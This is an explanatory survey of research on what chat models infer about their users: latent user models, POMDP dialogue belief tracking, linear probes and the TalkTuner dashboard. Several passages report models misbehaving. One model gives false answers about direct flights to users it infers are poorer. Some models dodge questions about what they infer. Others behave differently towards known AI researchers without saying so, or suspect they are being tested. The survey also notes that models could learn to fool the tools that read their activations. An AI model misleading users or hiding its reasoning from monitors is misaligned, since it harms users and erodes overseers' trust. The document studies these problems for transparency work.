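# Monitoring what chat models infer about their users through dialogue belief tracking

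## What a chat model infers about its user

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude form assumptions about their users, including their age, location, knowledge and goals. The models adapt their answers to these assumptions but seldom state them. Researchers usually call the full set of assumptions the "user model". The term "latent user model" is less ambiguous because it distinguishes the assumptions from the language model that holds them.

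Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, though the user never said which currency to compare with the dollar. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer this example in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* and give two reasons to think the model is inferring something about the user. The behaviour is consistent, because the model also answers a question about "the capital" with Paris. It also changes with the evidence, so if the user mentions Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, the replies assume Japan. The inference may well be wrong, since tourists also talk about the Eiffel Tower.

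### Where the inference sits

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. For every token it computes a long list of numbers, which each of its layers then recomputes using the text so far. These lists are the model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers. The model turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token only at the very end, so the activations can contain a good deal of information about the user that never appears in the model's output.

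In some languages, a chat model's grammar reveals part of what it infers about its user. In Portuguese, for example, the model often has to choose a gender for the person it addresses. Harvard researchers Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg described a conversation in which ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user, even while helping to pick clothes for a formal event, and switched to feminine forms when the user mentioned wearing a dress. They guessed that the model has some feature for the user's gender in every language, and that English just hides it.

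In a more recent case, Anthropic found in testing that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examined the model's activations with a decoder, which is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the word to champagne. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the decoder mentioned the language well before the model wrote anything in it. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the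 original language, which had taught the model to look for signs that a user writing in ordinary English was a native speaker of another language.

Ordinary training encourages such inferences even without a fault of that kind. A model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text by unknown writers, and whatever it can infer about a writer improves its predictions. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 research post, tested GPT-3.5, now several generations old, on about 300 words from each of a set of dating profiles. The model identified the writer's gender correctly 86% of the time, compared with 50% for a baseline using only the make-up of the population. It also beat the baseline on education, 79% to 56%, but did worse on sexual orientation, 67% to 93%.

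After that, developers usually train the model on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's replies, and training makes the replies they prefer more likely. But raters have different preferences. A beginner may prefer a simple explanation, an expert may prefer an exact one, and someone with firm political views may like to hear them repeated. A model that can estimate who is reading will therefore earn more reward than one that writes the same way for everyone. Choi and colleagues point out that this holds whether the model earns the reward by being useful or by exploiting gaps in the rater's judgement. This argument from incentives is persuasive, but it does not show which inferences a given model will make.

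### Four things that can come apart

In an invented example, a woman in Geneva writes to a chat model in English, with British spelling, and mentions that she took her nieces up the Eiffel Tower on Saturday. The ground truth, meaning what is actually true of the user, is that she lives in Switzerland. A perfect reading of the model's activations would show that they lean towards France. This is the inference itself, which is part of the latent user model. When she asks where it thinks she lives, the model replies that it can't be sure, but that her spelling suggests Britain. This is its elicited belief, meaning what a model replies to a direct question about its user. She then asks where to renew her driving licence, and the model directs her to the Department of Motor Vehicles, an American office. Its revealed belief, meaning what its behaviour on follow-up requests shows it assumes, is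 that she lives in the United States.

The same conversation yields Switzerland, France, Britain and the United States. Choi and colleagues found that models tend to assume "USA" when they have little else to go on, which makes the last answer less surprising. That default may override a weak inference towards France on some requests but not on others.

Asking a chat model what it assumes about its user may be unreliable, because the answer is itself generated text and training has shaped how models talk about sensitive subjects. Choi and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. When asked the user's gender, Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of two open models, was right 56% of the time. The 70B version was right 26% of the time when it could answer freely and 6% on multiple choice. Guessing at random between male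 and female would do far better than the 70B model did, so evasion seems a likelier explanation than ignorance. The researchers suggest that asking may get less reliable as models get more capable, which is plausible, but two models and one attribute are weak evidence of a trend.

A monitor should try to match what the model believes about its user, even when the belief is false, because the model can act on its mistakes. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, but they use elicited beliefs as their standard. These are the probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice options, chosen because a model may refuse or hedge when it answers freely. Choi and colleagues use revealed beliefs, which an automated judge gathers from the model's replies to follow-up requests. Revealed beliefs are closer to what users experience, while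 elicited beliefs are easier to measure for many attributes at once. Results based on one standard may not hold for the other.

Neither gives direct access to the inference in the activations. Choi and colleagues allow that a model's "true" representation of an attribute may not even be a well-defined object. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the underlying beliefs unobservable, so they vary the circumstances and check whether the reading changes as it should. They tested one belief that bears on all the others, which is whether the conversation is a test or real use. According to Anthropic, the decoder found signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. This difference is in the expected direction, but the decoder sometimes invents details, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

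### What models infer

Researchers have mostly studied demographic attributes such as age, gender and ethnicity, partly because they can check them. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one neutral and one with cues such as slang, foods or hobbies. Neither conversation named a group, and each ended with a request for five films. Cues that suggested a Black user or a child changed the recommendations in all five models tested, while cues that suggested a white user changed them in none. This may be because the models' default list already suits the user they assume by default, though the experiment was not designed to show that. Where recommendations did shift, larger shifts often came with larger differences in activations, with a correlation as high as 0.87.

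A model may also infer which particular person is typing. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note that the coding tool Claude Code gives the model a logged-in user's email address, and that models can recognise some authors from their style alone. They found that several models behave differently towards certain well-known AI researchers and rarely mention it in their written reasoning.

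A model that helps with code may well estimate the programmer's expertise and pitch its explanations accordingly. A model may also infer opinions, such as what the user holds to be true or how they vote, and preferences, which can be as slight as a liking for short answers. *Language Models Model Us* tested demographics only because labelled data existed for them, and it argues that an author's beliefs, personality and credulity matter much more. That seems right for anyone worried about manipulation, because a person's age is less useful to a manipulator than how readily that person trusts a confident answer.

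The evidence on emotional state is more recent. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they report in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. *When emotion descriptors fail* describes their study as covering the user's emotions as well as the assistant's.

Models also infer a user's intent. When Holmov and colleagues changed the intent that a model attributed to its user but kept a harmful request the same, the model's tendency to refuse changed. Two people who type the same question may therefore get different treatment because of something earlier in the conversation. The study also looks at the user's interaction style and trust in AI.

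### When adapting to the user is legitimate

Much of this adaptation is welcome. An eight-year-old and a physics postgraduate need different explanations of gravity, and a question about renewing a licence can't be answered usefully without knowing the country. Adaptation becomes a problem when it deprives the user of something they would have wanted. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked a chat model about transport to Hawaii, and its answer included both direct and connecting flights. When they set the model's internal representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights. It would have been reasonable to list the cheaper connecting flights first for a poorer traveller, but the model instead gave false information that the traveller would have no reason to suspect.

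Choi and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that an adaptation is probably legitimate if the user would endorse it knowing what the model inferred and how the inference changed the answer. The Hawaii reply clearly fails this test, and the simpler account of gravity passes.

The rule cannot settle cases where other people's safety is at stake, because someone who wants help with a crime will not endorse a refusal that rests on a correct reading of their intent. Some users might also knowingly endorse flattery, and people differ over which inferences they can accept, a question *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) studies by asking users. The rule still works well enough for judging whether an adaptation serves the user it is aimed at, and it highlights that users are not fully informed at present. Yan and colleagues observe that users cannot see the signal that shapes the answers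 they receive, contest it or opt out.

### Showing the user what the model assumes

In an early proposal, *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued that chatbots should have a dashboard beside the conversation, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. It would show the state of the system's model of itself and its model of the user. They wanted a warning light for signs that the system was judging the user harshly, as when a Bing chatbot told someone "You have not been a good user". They also thought the dashboard should show unsteady readings, so that if the system wavers over whether it is talking to an adult or a child, the user can clarify.

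Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument tentative and untested, and said they had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. They also expected awkward choices, because an accurate estimate of a programmer's skill might reassure one person and insult another. A year later, Chen and colleagues, including both of them, built a working version that showed live estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. In *Dashboards for AI*, a later version of the proposal, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) took up two objections. A malicious user might use the display to push a chatbot into a harmful state, and a model might learn to fool the tools that read its activations. They judged the first risk worth running, as with a speedometer that tempts some drivers to speed, and left the second largely open. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations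 as New Modes of Interactivity*, surveyed interfaces that let people work with a model's internals and found that most serve expert auditors, so ordinary users have gained little so far.

An example in the 2023 essay shows why such a display is hard to build. The screen in a Tesla can draw the cars and lanes that the system has detected because engineers designed the system's model of the road. Engineers also designed the models that older dialogue systems kept of their users. A flight-booking system, for example, kept a belief state *b*, a probability distribution over what the user might want, such as 0.7 for Boston, 0.2 for Austin, and the rest spread over other cities. It revised these probabilities after each thing the user said. Its policy π, the rule that picks the next action, took the belief state as input, so the next action was π(*b*). A designer could print *b* to see what the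 system assumed.

A chat model has no explicit belief state *b*. It turns the conversation *x* into a reply through activations *h*(*x*), which mix anything it has inferred about the user with grammar, topic and plans for the next sentence. A monitor therefore has to estimate the model's beliefs about the user from *h*(*x*). The model may be wrong about the user, and the monitor may also be wrong about the model. A readout of "Male, 80%" could mean either that the model gives an 80% probability that the user is male, or that the monitor gives an 80% probability that the model has inferred this.

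Checking a monitor's readout against the facts does not show whether it reports what the model believes. A monitor that always named the user's true gender would misreport the model's belief whenever the model had the gender wrong. On the PRISM conversations, the decoder that Choi and colleagues trained for Llama 3.1 8B matched the model's revealed belief more often (73% of the time) than the user's actual gender (61%), as a monitor should.

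## How earlier dialogue systems tracked what a user wanted

Designers gave dialogue systems an explicit belief state *b* because speech recognisers made so many mistakes. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reports that recognisers got 15% to 30% of words wrong in many real settings, such as cars and public places. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reports that recognisers in AT&T's commercial telephone systems got 92% of replies to yes-or-no questions right, but only 78% of replies that named a US city and state. Nearly all the errors on yes-or-no questions came from callers who said something else, perhaps because they had changed the subject or were talking to a colleague in the room. Each result came with a confidence score, but the scores of right and wrong results overlapped, so any cut-off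 accepted some errors and rejected some correct results.

If a system committed to one interpretation of what the caller said, a single error could disrupt the rest of the call. In a conversation that Williams reprints, a travel system from Carnegie Mellon University asked for the caller's full name, and the recogniser turned the answer into "Athens in Akron". The system then asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece. The caller said "neither", got the same question again, and gave in and chose Georgia. When the system began to book a flight from Athens, the caller had to start over.

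Designers usually wrote such systems as flow charts, in which each box was something for the system to say and each arrow was a possible reply. Williams estimates that a large commercial design might fill 100 pages and cover perhaps 1,000 situations. Designers added confirmation questions ("Flying to Boston, is that right?") to catch errors. Every confirmation made the call longer, though, and designers had difficulty judging by hand when one was worth the time.

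### The belief state and its update

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models how a system acts when it must infer the true state from noisy observations. It is a tuple (*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, *O*, *Z*, γ, *b*₀). *S* is the set of possible states, *A* is the set of actions the system can take, and *O* is the set of observations it can receive. *T* gives the probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ after action *a*, and *Z* gives the probability P(*o*′ | *s*′, *a*) of observing *o*′ in the new state. *R* is the reward for taking an action in a state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and *b*₀ is the belief state before anyone has spoken. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

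*Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2001) describes one of the first dialogue systems of this kind, a virtual guide to the Forbidden City in Beijing. The model had eight visitor intentions, based on whether the visitor wanted to go to a place or ask about it, whether the place was a hall or a gate, and whether the question concerned its height or its size. Combining these with five conditions of the conversation, such as silence or noise, gave 40 states. The guide had 18 actions, including several ways of asking and checking, and 25 possible observations.

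After each turn the system replaces its belief state *b* with a new one, *b*′:

*b*′(*s*′) = η · P(*o*′ | *s*′, *a*) · Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*)

The update applies Bayes' rule once per turn. The sum gives the probability of each new state after the system's action but before the new observation, taking into account every state the conversation might have been in and how probable each was. The factor in front of the sum then gives more weight to states that make the observation *o*′ more likely. The constant η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

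In a 2007 article on POMDPs for spoken dialogue, Jason Williams and Steve Young split the hidden state into three parts, and most later systems kept the split. The parts are the user's goal *g*, what the user actually said last, *u*, and the dialogue history *h*. With some assumptions about which part depends on which, the update becomes:

*b*′(*g*′, *u*′, *h*′) = η · P(*o*′ | *u*′) · P(*u*′ | *g*′, *a*) · Σ P(*g*′ | *g*, *a*) · P(*h*′ | *g*′, *u*′, *h*, *a*) · *b*(*g*, *h*)

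The sum runs over all earlier goals *g* and histories *h*. Each of the four conditional probabilities is a small model that a designer can write by hand or fit to data separately.

P(*o*′ | *u*′) is the observation model, which describes the recogniser's mistakes. A recogniser returns a list of guesses with probabilities, for example 0.7 for Austin and 0.1 for Boston. If it can recognise 100 cities, the other 98 share the remaining 0.2, or about 0.002 each. According to Williams, when the top guess is wrong, the right answer is further down the list about half the time, so the whole list is worth keeping.

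P(*u*′ | *g*′, *a*) is the user response model, the probability that a user with goal *g*′ says *u*′ after the system's action *a*. Older papers often call it the "user model", which is confusing here because it describes how users in general talk, while a chat model's latent user model concerns one particular user. Someone who has just heard "Where do you want to go?" will probably name a destination. The update can therefore rank "to Boston" above a guess that the recogniser scored higher but that doesn't answer the question. *Still Talking to Machines (Cognitively Speaking)* (Young, 2010) describes this as a very effective filter for errors, especially in noisy conditions.

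The goal transition model, P(*g*′ | *g*, *a*), accounts for users changing their minds. Many designers assumed that users rarely or never did. The last factor, the history model, records how far the conversation has got with each slot, meaning each piece of information the system needs, such as the destination. Thomson and Young (2010), in *Bayesian update of dialogue state*, found that three values were normally enough: nothing said, mentioned, and grounded. Grounded roughly means that the system and the user have established the information between them.

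A POMDP system can combine weak evidence from several turns. Suppose a speech recogniser returns the same city twice, each time with a confidence below the designer's cut-off of 0.40. A flow-chart system discards both results and asks a third time, whereas a POMDP system may by then assign the city a fairly high probability. It can also settle on an answer that ranked second in two successive lists of guesses, if a different guess ranked first each time.

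### Acting on an uncertain belief

The hidden state can include more than the caller's request. Williams notes that designers may add the user's expertise or stress, and expertise makes a convenient example because a chat model may infer it too. Suppose a technical help line starts with a probability of 0.3 that a caller is a novice. The caller asks a question that novices ask with probability 0.6 and experts with probability 0.1. Expertise doesn't change during the call, so the update only has to weigh the evidence:

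P(novice | question) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

This assumes the system recognised the question correctly. Suppose instead the recogniser reports this question 80% of the time when a caller asks it, and 10% of the time when the caller says something else. The probability of this report is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 for a novice and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 for an expert. The same report now raises the belief that the caller is a novice only to 0.57.

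The system then has to decide how to answer. A simple explanation carries a penalty of 1 if the caller is an expert, because it wastes some of their time. Jargon carries a penalty of 3 if the caller is a novice, who may understand nothing. The system can also ask how well the caller knows the subject, which carries a penalty of 0.4 for any caller. If *p* is the probability that the caller is a novice, the average penalty is 1 − *p* for simplifying and 3*p* for using jargon.

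| Probability of a novice | Simplify | Use jargon | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | **0.40** |
| 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.70 | **0.40** |
| 0.72 | **0.28** | 2.16 | 0.40 |

The system should ask when the probability that the caller is not an expert is 0.30, and simplify when it is 0.72. Asking is best between about 0.13 and 0.60, so the chance of having misheard is just enough to make the question worthwhile. A system that kept only its most likely guess would treat the caller as an expert at 0.30 and use jargon, which is the worst option at that probability.

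The fixed cost of 0.4 assumes that the caller's answer settles the matter. If callers described their own expertise correctly only 75% of the time, acting on their answers would still cost another 0.4 on average in mistakes, and asking would cost 0.8 in all. From a belief of 0.30 it would then be better to simplify straight away, at 0.7. A POMDP handles such cases by looking ahead. The best policy satisfies

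*V*(*b*) = maxₐ [ *r*(*b*, *a*) + γ · Σₒ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) · *V*(*b*′) ]

where *V*(*b*) is the most reward the system can expect from belief state *b* onwards, *r*(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward, and *b*′ is the belief state that follows observation *o*. A question has a cost in the first term and earns it back, if at all, in the second, because later decisions start from a better belief.

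### Why exact tracking fails

This arithmetic is easy for two kinds of caller but impossible at a realistic size. Williams counts the steps for a small task with four slots, such as the origin, destination, date and time of a journey. If each slot has 1,000 possible values, there are 10¹² possible goals and about as many possible utterances. A direct update goes through every combination of old goal, new goal, old utterance and new utterance, which takes 10⁴⁸ steps. The system has to finish them before the caller notices a pause.

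*The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management* (Young, Schatzmann and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that separates possible user goals only when the conversation gives a reason to. The system groups goals it can't yet distinguish into partitions and keeps one probability for each partition, rather than one for each goal. At the start of a call, a single partition contains every possible goal, and the system splits it as information arrives.

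Williams illustrates the idea with a voice dialler. After the recogniser returns "Jason", the system has one partition for people called Jason and one for everyone else. The recogniser then returns a list with Wilson at 0.6 and Williams at 0.1. The system splits both partitions on these surnames, making six, then updates their probabilities and merges the least likely ones. Jason Williams is then the most likely, at 0.62, although the recogniser scored Wilson six times as high as Williams. This is because the prior made Jason Williams ten times as likely as Jason Wilson, and the system could use that prior because each partition kept the first name and surname together.

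The Cambridge version of the system typically kept between 300 and 3,000 partitions. Its main weakness was in handling users who changed their minds. Once the system had divided up the goals, moving probability from one partition back to another was awkward, so the designers assumed that a user's goal hardly ever changed.

Thomson and Young instead broke the goal into slots and treated most slots as independent. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which. Imagine a tourist information system with 10 types of venue, 20 areas, 3 price ranges and 30 kinds of food. A full table of the combinations has 18,000 entries. If price and food depend only on the type of venue, and the area depends on nothing else, then

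P(type, area, price, food) ≈ P(type) · P(area) · P(price | type) · P(food | type)

and 360 numbers are enough. Thomson and Young updated the network with loopy belief propagation, an approximate method in which neighbouring parts of the network repeatedly exchange summaries of their current probabilities. To save more time, they grouped together all the values that nobody had mentioned, which usually left only two or three groups to update in each slot.

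This design works well when a user switches from Chinese food to Italian, but it doesn't capture real connections between slots, such as the fact that most restaurants are in the centre of town. Williams wrote in 2010 that no technique could yet handle any number of values, changing goals and a full joint distribution at the same time.

### Learning a policy from simulated users

Finding the best action for every possible belief state was even harder, so designers gave the policy only a summary of the belief state, typically 5 to 25 features such as the probability of the most likely goal. The policy picked a general action such as "confirm", and a simple rule filled in the details, usually by choosing the most likely value to confirm. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy by trial and error to increase its reward. In one common scheme, the system earned 20 points for a successful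 dialogue and lost one point for each turn.

A policy might need around 100,000 dialogues to learn this way, far more than real people would be willing to hold, so researchers wrote programs that simulated users. A user simulator starts with a goal, chooses replies that fit it, and passes them through a model of recognition errors. Lison (2013), in *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management*, built one from eight recorded conversations, about 50 minutes altogether, in which people gave instructions to a small robot that a hidden person controlled.

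Young and colleagues warn that policy learning is extremely good at exploiting any inconsistency in the simulated user, so a policy can score very well in simulation and do poorly with real callers. Testing on a different simulator catches some of these failures. Rewards from real people were not an easy substitute, because many people would say they got everything they asked for just to be polite.

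Even so, belief tracking helped when speech recognition was poor. Young and colleagues reproduce a simulated comparison in which a hand-written system did as well as the belief-tracking systems at low error rates but fell behind as errors increased. In 2010, two POMDP systems took live calls about buses in Pittsburgh. The established hand-written system did slightly better when it recognised nearly every word, but both POMDP systems did better in heavy noise, despite very short development times. The live result is more convincing because the callers were real people rather than simulated users.

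### From flow charts to language models

Dialogue systems built as flow charts did not represent uncertainty or learn a policy for choosing actions. Around 2000, several groups used ordinary Markov decision processes, which learned a policy but kept only one guess about the user. Others used Bayesian networks, which tracked uncertainty but relied on rules to choose actions. Thomson and Young present the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) as combining the two approaches.

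All the trackers described so far are generative, meaning they model how a goal leads to an utterance and an utterance to a recognition result, then work backwards from the result to the goal. A discriminative tracker learns to predict the goal directly from features of the dialogue, using conversations that people have labelled with the correct goal. It can use any feature that improves its predictions without modelling how that feature arose. But it needs a lot of labelled data, and it has no separate user response model for a designer to inspect.

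By then researchers were treating the task as its own field, called dialogue state tracking. A tracker estimates at each turn what the user wants and what has been settled, based on the whole dialogue so far. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Raux and Henderson, 2016) credits a set of shared tests with the move to discriminative trackers. The tests also encouraged models that treat a dialogue as a sequence, and trackers that take the speech recogniser's output directly.

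The next trackers used neural networks. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) describes trackers that copy values from the conversation or choose which slots to update. From about 2020, researchers increasingly combined tracking, policy and reply in a single pretrained language model, which writes the state as text (for example, "food = Italian, area = north") before it answers. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) still trains and scores tracking as one part of such a model.

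A general chat model can do the same from instructions alone. In *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025), models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were given a description of the task, definitions of the slots and the dialogue so far, and replied with slot-value pairs. A developer can still read this state, but it contains only one value per slot, whereas the older systems gave a probability for each possible value. The usual score counts a turn as correct only if every slot is correct, so a model gets no credit for marking a value as uncertain.

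Scores on this strict measure remain modest for speech. *Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025) reports results on SpokenWOZ, a collection of spoken task dialogues. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, got the complete state right on 43% of turns after training for the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without that training, got 26.5% right, which was worse than a trained Gemma with only a billion parameters (35.6%). Google has since replaced that Gemini model, so the figures are better evidence of the value of training on the task than of what the best models can do now.

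The labels used to test trackers have also contained many errors. *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) calls MultiWOZ, a collection of written dialogues, the de facto standard for testing trackers. The first revision of MultiWOZ corrected labels across more than 40% of the turns, and three more revisions followed.

Dokme and Heck tested whether writing out the state helps a language model perform its task. They had five open models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, search a database on behalf of simulated users, with 1,000 goals per model. The models first worked straight from the conversation. In other runs, either the same model wrote out the full state before each search, or a small, separately trained T5 tracker supplied it. Dokme and Heck also built a controller that uses the model's activations to identify which slots are active and takes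 their values from the user's own words. It edits the model's search only where the search differs from those slots and values.

| Method | Searches exactly right | Tasks completed | Correct searches left correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 32% | 27% | 100% |
| Model writes the state (ten examples in prompt) | 39% | 36% | 52% |
| Trained T5 tracker | 55% | 37% | 65% |
| Controller using activations | 62% | 37% | 97% |
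| True state, for comparison | 98% | 42% | n/a |

Writing out the state helped overall, but it also caused errors in nearly half of the searches that the model would have got right without it. The T5 tracker produced better searches than the prompted models, although it is more than a hundred times smaller than any of them. Even supplying the true state raised the completion rate to only 42%, so most of the failures in this set-up must have had causes other than tracking.

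### Which assumptions fail for a chat model

The older method relied on a fixed list of slots. The tourist information system that Young describes tracked about 20 concepts, which its designers took from the database it searched. No such list exists for what a chat model might infer. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, inferred that a person writing ordinary English was a native Russian speaker, and nobody would have thought to include a slot for that. A monitor can still work from its own list, but it may miss whatever the list leaves out.

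The update also relied on the user having a goal and cooperating to help the system understand it. In a call that Young quotes, the system offers a Chinese restaurant by the river, and the caller says "No I want Cherry Hinton", naming another part of town. Young and colleagues suggest that a designer might give zero probability to any utterance that contradicts the user's goal.

The assumption still holds for the request itself with most people who use a chat model, but it fails for most of the other things the model infers. People seldom write to convey their age or how readily they trust a confident answer, and some would rather hide it. Typing removes most of the doubt about which words the user chose, but doubt about the person remains, partly because the evidence is weaker. The help-line question was six times as likely to come from a novice as from an expert. Few remarks separate older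 users from younger ones that sharply, so a good user response model for age would be much harder to write.

In a POMDP system, the policy chose actions using only the belief state *b*, so a detail that had dropped out of *b* could no longer affect what the system did. Of the assumptions behind these systems, this one fails most completely for chat models, because a chat model's reply can draw on anything in the conversation, including things the user has taken back.

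Dokme and Heck found direct evidence of this in cases where a model searched for a value that the user had already replaced. Hiding the outdated mention from the model and running the search again corrected 17 of 28 such errors in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 47 of 121 in a Llama model with 8 billion, while hiding unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%. In a separate test, larger models were much better at choosing the current value: Qwen 7B got 3% of the paired dialogues right, and Llama 70B got 72%. The best current models may therefore make this mistake far less often, but they can still read the outdated mention.

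An accurate readout of a chat model's inferences is thus a weaker guide to its behaviour than *b* was. The model may act on something the readout omits or fail to act on something the readout shows. Qwen 7B left 687 of its users' requirements out of its searches. In 197 of those cases, its activations indicated that the slot was active, and it did not favour a wrong value when the researchers supplied the slot's name.

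## Reading user attributes with linear probes

Dokme and Heck used a model's activations to identify which slots of a request were active. Other researchers look in the activations for attributes of the user. Their simplest tool is the linear probe, a classifier that predicts one attribute from the activations at one point in a conversation. Probes take little compute to train and leave the model unchanged. Much of the early evidence for latent user models comes from probes, but a high probe score can be weaker evidence than it appears.

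### Building a probe

Training a probe requires conversations labelled with the user attribute. Few real conversations have such labels, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat-13B write conversations between an assistant and an imaginary user. A typical instruction gave the user's gender and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." The label therefore records the attribute assigned to the imaginary user, not what LLaMa2Chat inferred when it later processed the conversation.

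The researchers then run each conversation through the model under study and save the activations at one token in one layer. Chen and colleagues added the start of a reply, "I think the gender of this user is", and saved the activations at its last token, where the model is about to name a gender. These activations are a list of 5,120 numbers, written *h*.

The probe turns that list into a probability:

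*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The product *w* · *h* multiplies each number in *h* by its weight in *w* and adds up the results. The constant *b* shifts the total, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. In *What Gives You Away*, a post that replicates these probes on another model, a neutral message gave a total of about 2.75, which corresponds to a 0.94 probability of "male". Mentioning "dad of three" raised the total to 5.5 (0.996), and "mum of three" lowered it to 0 (0.50).

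Training chooses *w* and *b* to make this loss as small as possible:

*L* = −Σᵢ [ *y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ) ] + λ‖*w*‖²

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if conversation *i* has the label "male" and 0 otherwise. The sum grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual conversations.

Finally, the researchers test the probe on conversations they kept out of training. This is essential because a probe can have more weights than training examples. For gender, Chen and colleagues trained on 1,920 conversations, 80% of their 2,400. A linear classifier with 5,120 weights can usually fit that many examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so only the held-out score shows whether the probe works on new conversations.

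### TalkTuner

For their system, TalkTuner, Chen and colleagues generated 13,900 conversations covering four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three of socioeconomic status. They dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. At every layer, they trained a probe for each group to separate it from the others. At the best layer, the probes identified held-out users' attributes correctly 94% to 98% of the time.

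Asking the model worked much less well than probing it. When asked in the user's turn to name the user's gender, LLaMa2Chat got only 10% right, mostly because it declined to answer. It got 86% right when the researchers started its reply with "I think the gender of this user is". For one refusal, the researchers converted the activations at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The middle layers gave the correct gender, and the last two replaced it.

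The researchers also trained "control probes" on activations from the end of the user's last message. They used these for steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs to see how its output changes. They multiplied the probe's weights by 8 and added them to the activations in layers 20 to 29. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steering the model towards a different one of two contrasting groups each time, and GPT-4 judged which answer suited which group.

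GPT-4 matched the answers 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Steering with the original reading probes worked 80% to 93% of the time, although those probes were slightly better at predicting the labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes learned from activations that the model was using to prepare many kinds of answers. The project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, reports that the model recommended more expensive New York apartments and cars as the researchers steered harder towards "upper class".

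This is evidence that the directions the probes found can affect the model's answers. It is weaker evidence that they represent the user, since they might also encode the topics or vocabulary that the generating models associated with each group. In a 2025 follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues repeated the steering on 120 requests in several open models and report that it had the same effects as stating the user's attributes in the prompt. That result fits better with the directions representing the user.

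### The dashboard and its users

TalkTuner displays the probes' output in a dashboard beside the chat. Each attribute starts as "unknown", and after each turn the dashboard shows the most likely group with a percentage. The percentage is the probe's confidence in its prediction, not the model's confidence about the user. Users can also pin an attribute, which steers the model and regenerates the answer.

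Nineteen people tried the system in three tasks: choosing an outfit for a friend's birthday party, planning a trip and designing an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, the dashboard for another, and the dashboard with its controls for the third. After six turns the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average.

That number is less impressive given the participants' demographics. All of them had at least a college degree, and 17 were between 18 and 34. If the other two were under 65, a display permanently set to "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right 86% of the time. Across all turns, the dashboard was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). A default towards "male", like the one in the replication, would help explain the gap.

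Some of the dashboard's errors, though, matched how the model was treating the user, which is more useful evidence for a monitor than the 78% figure. One man found that the dashboard had labeled him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases.

Participants liked having the dashboard. On a seven-point scale, they rated their desire to see the user model at 6.11 on average and their desire to use the controls at 6.00. Nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings. One participant who asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got an eight-day one after setting socioeconomic status to low. Three got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings that produced a better answer didn't match her own profile.

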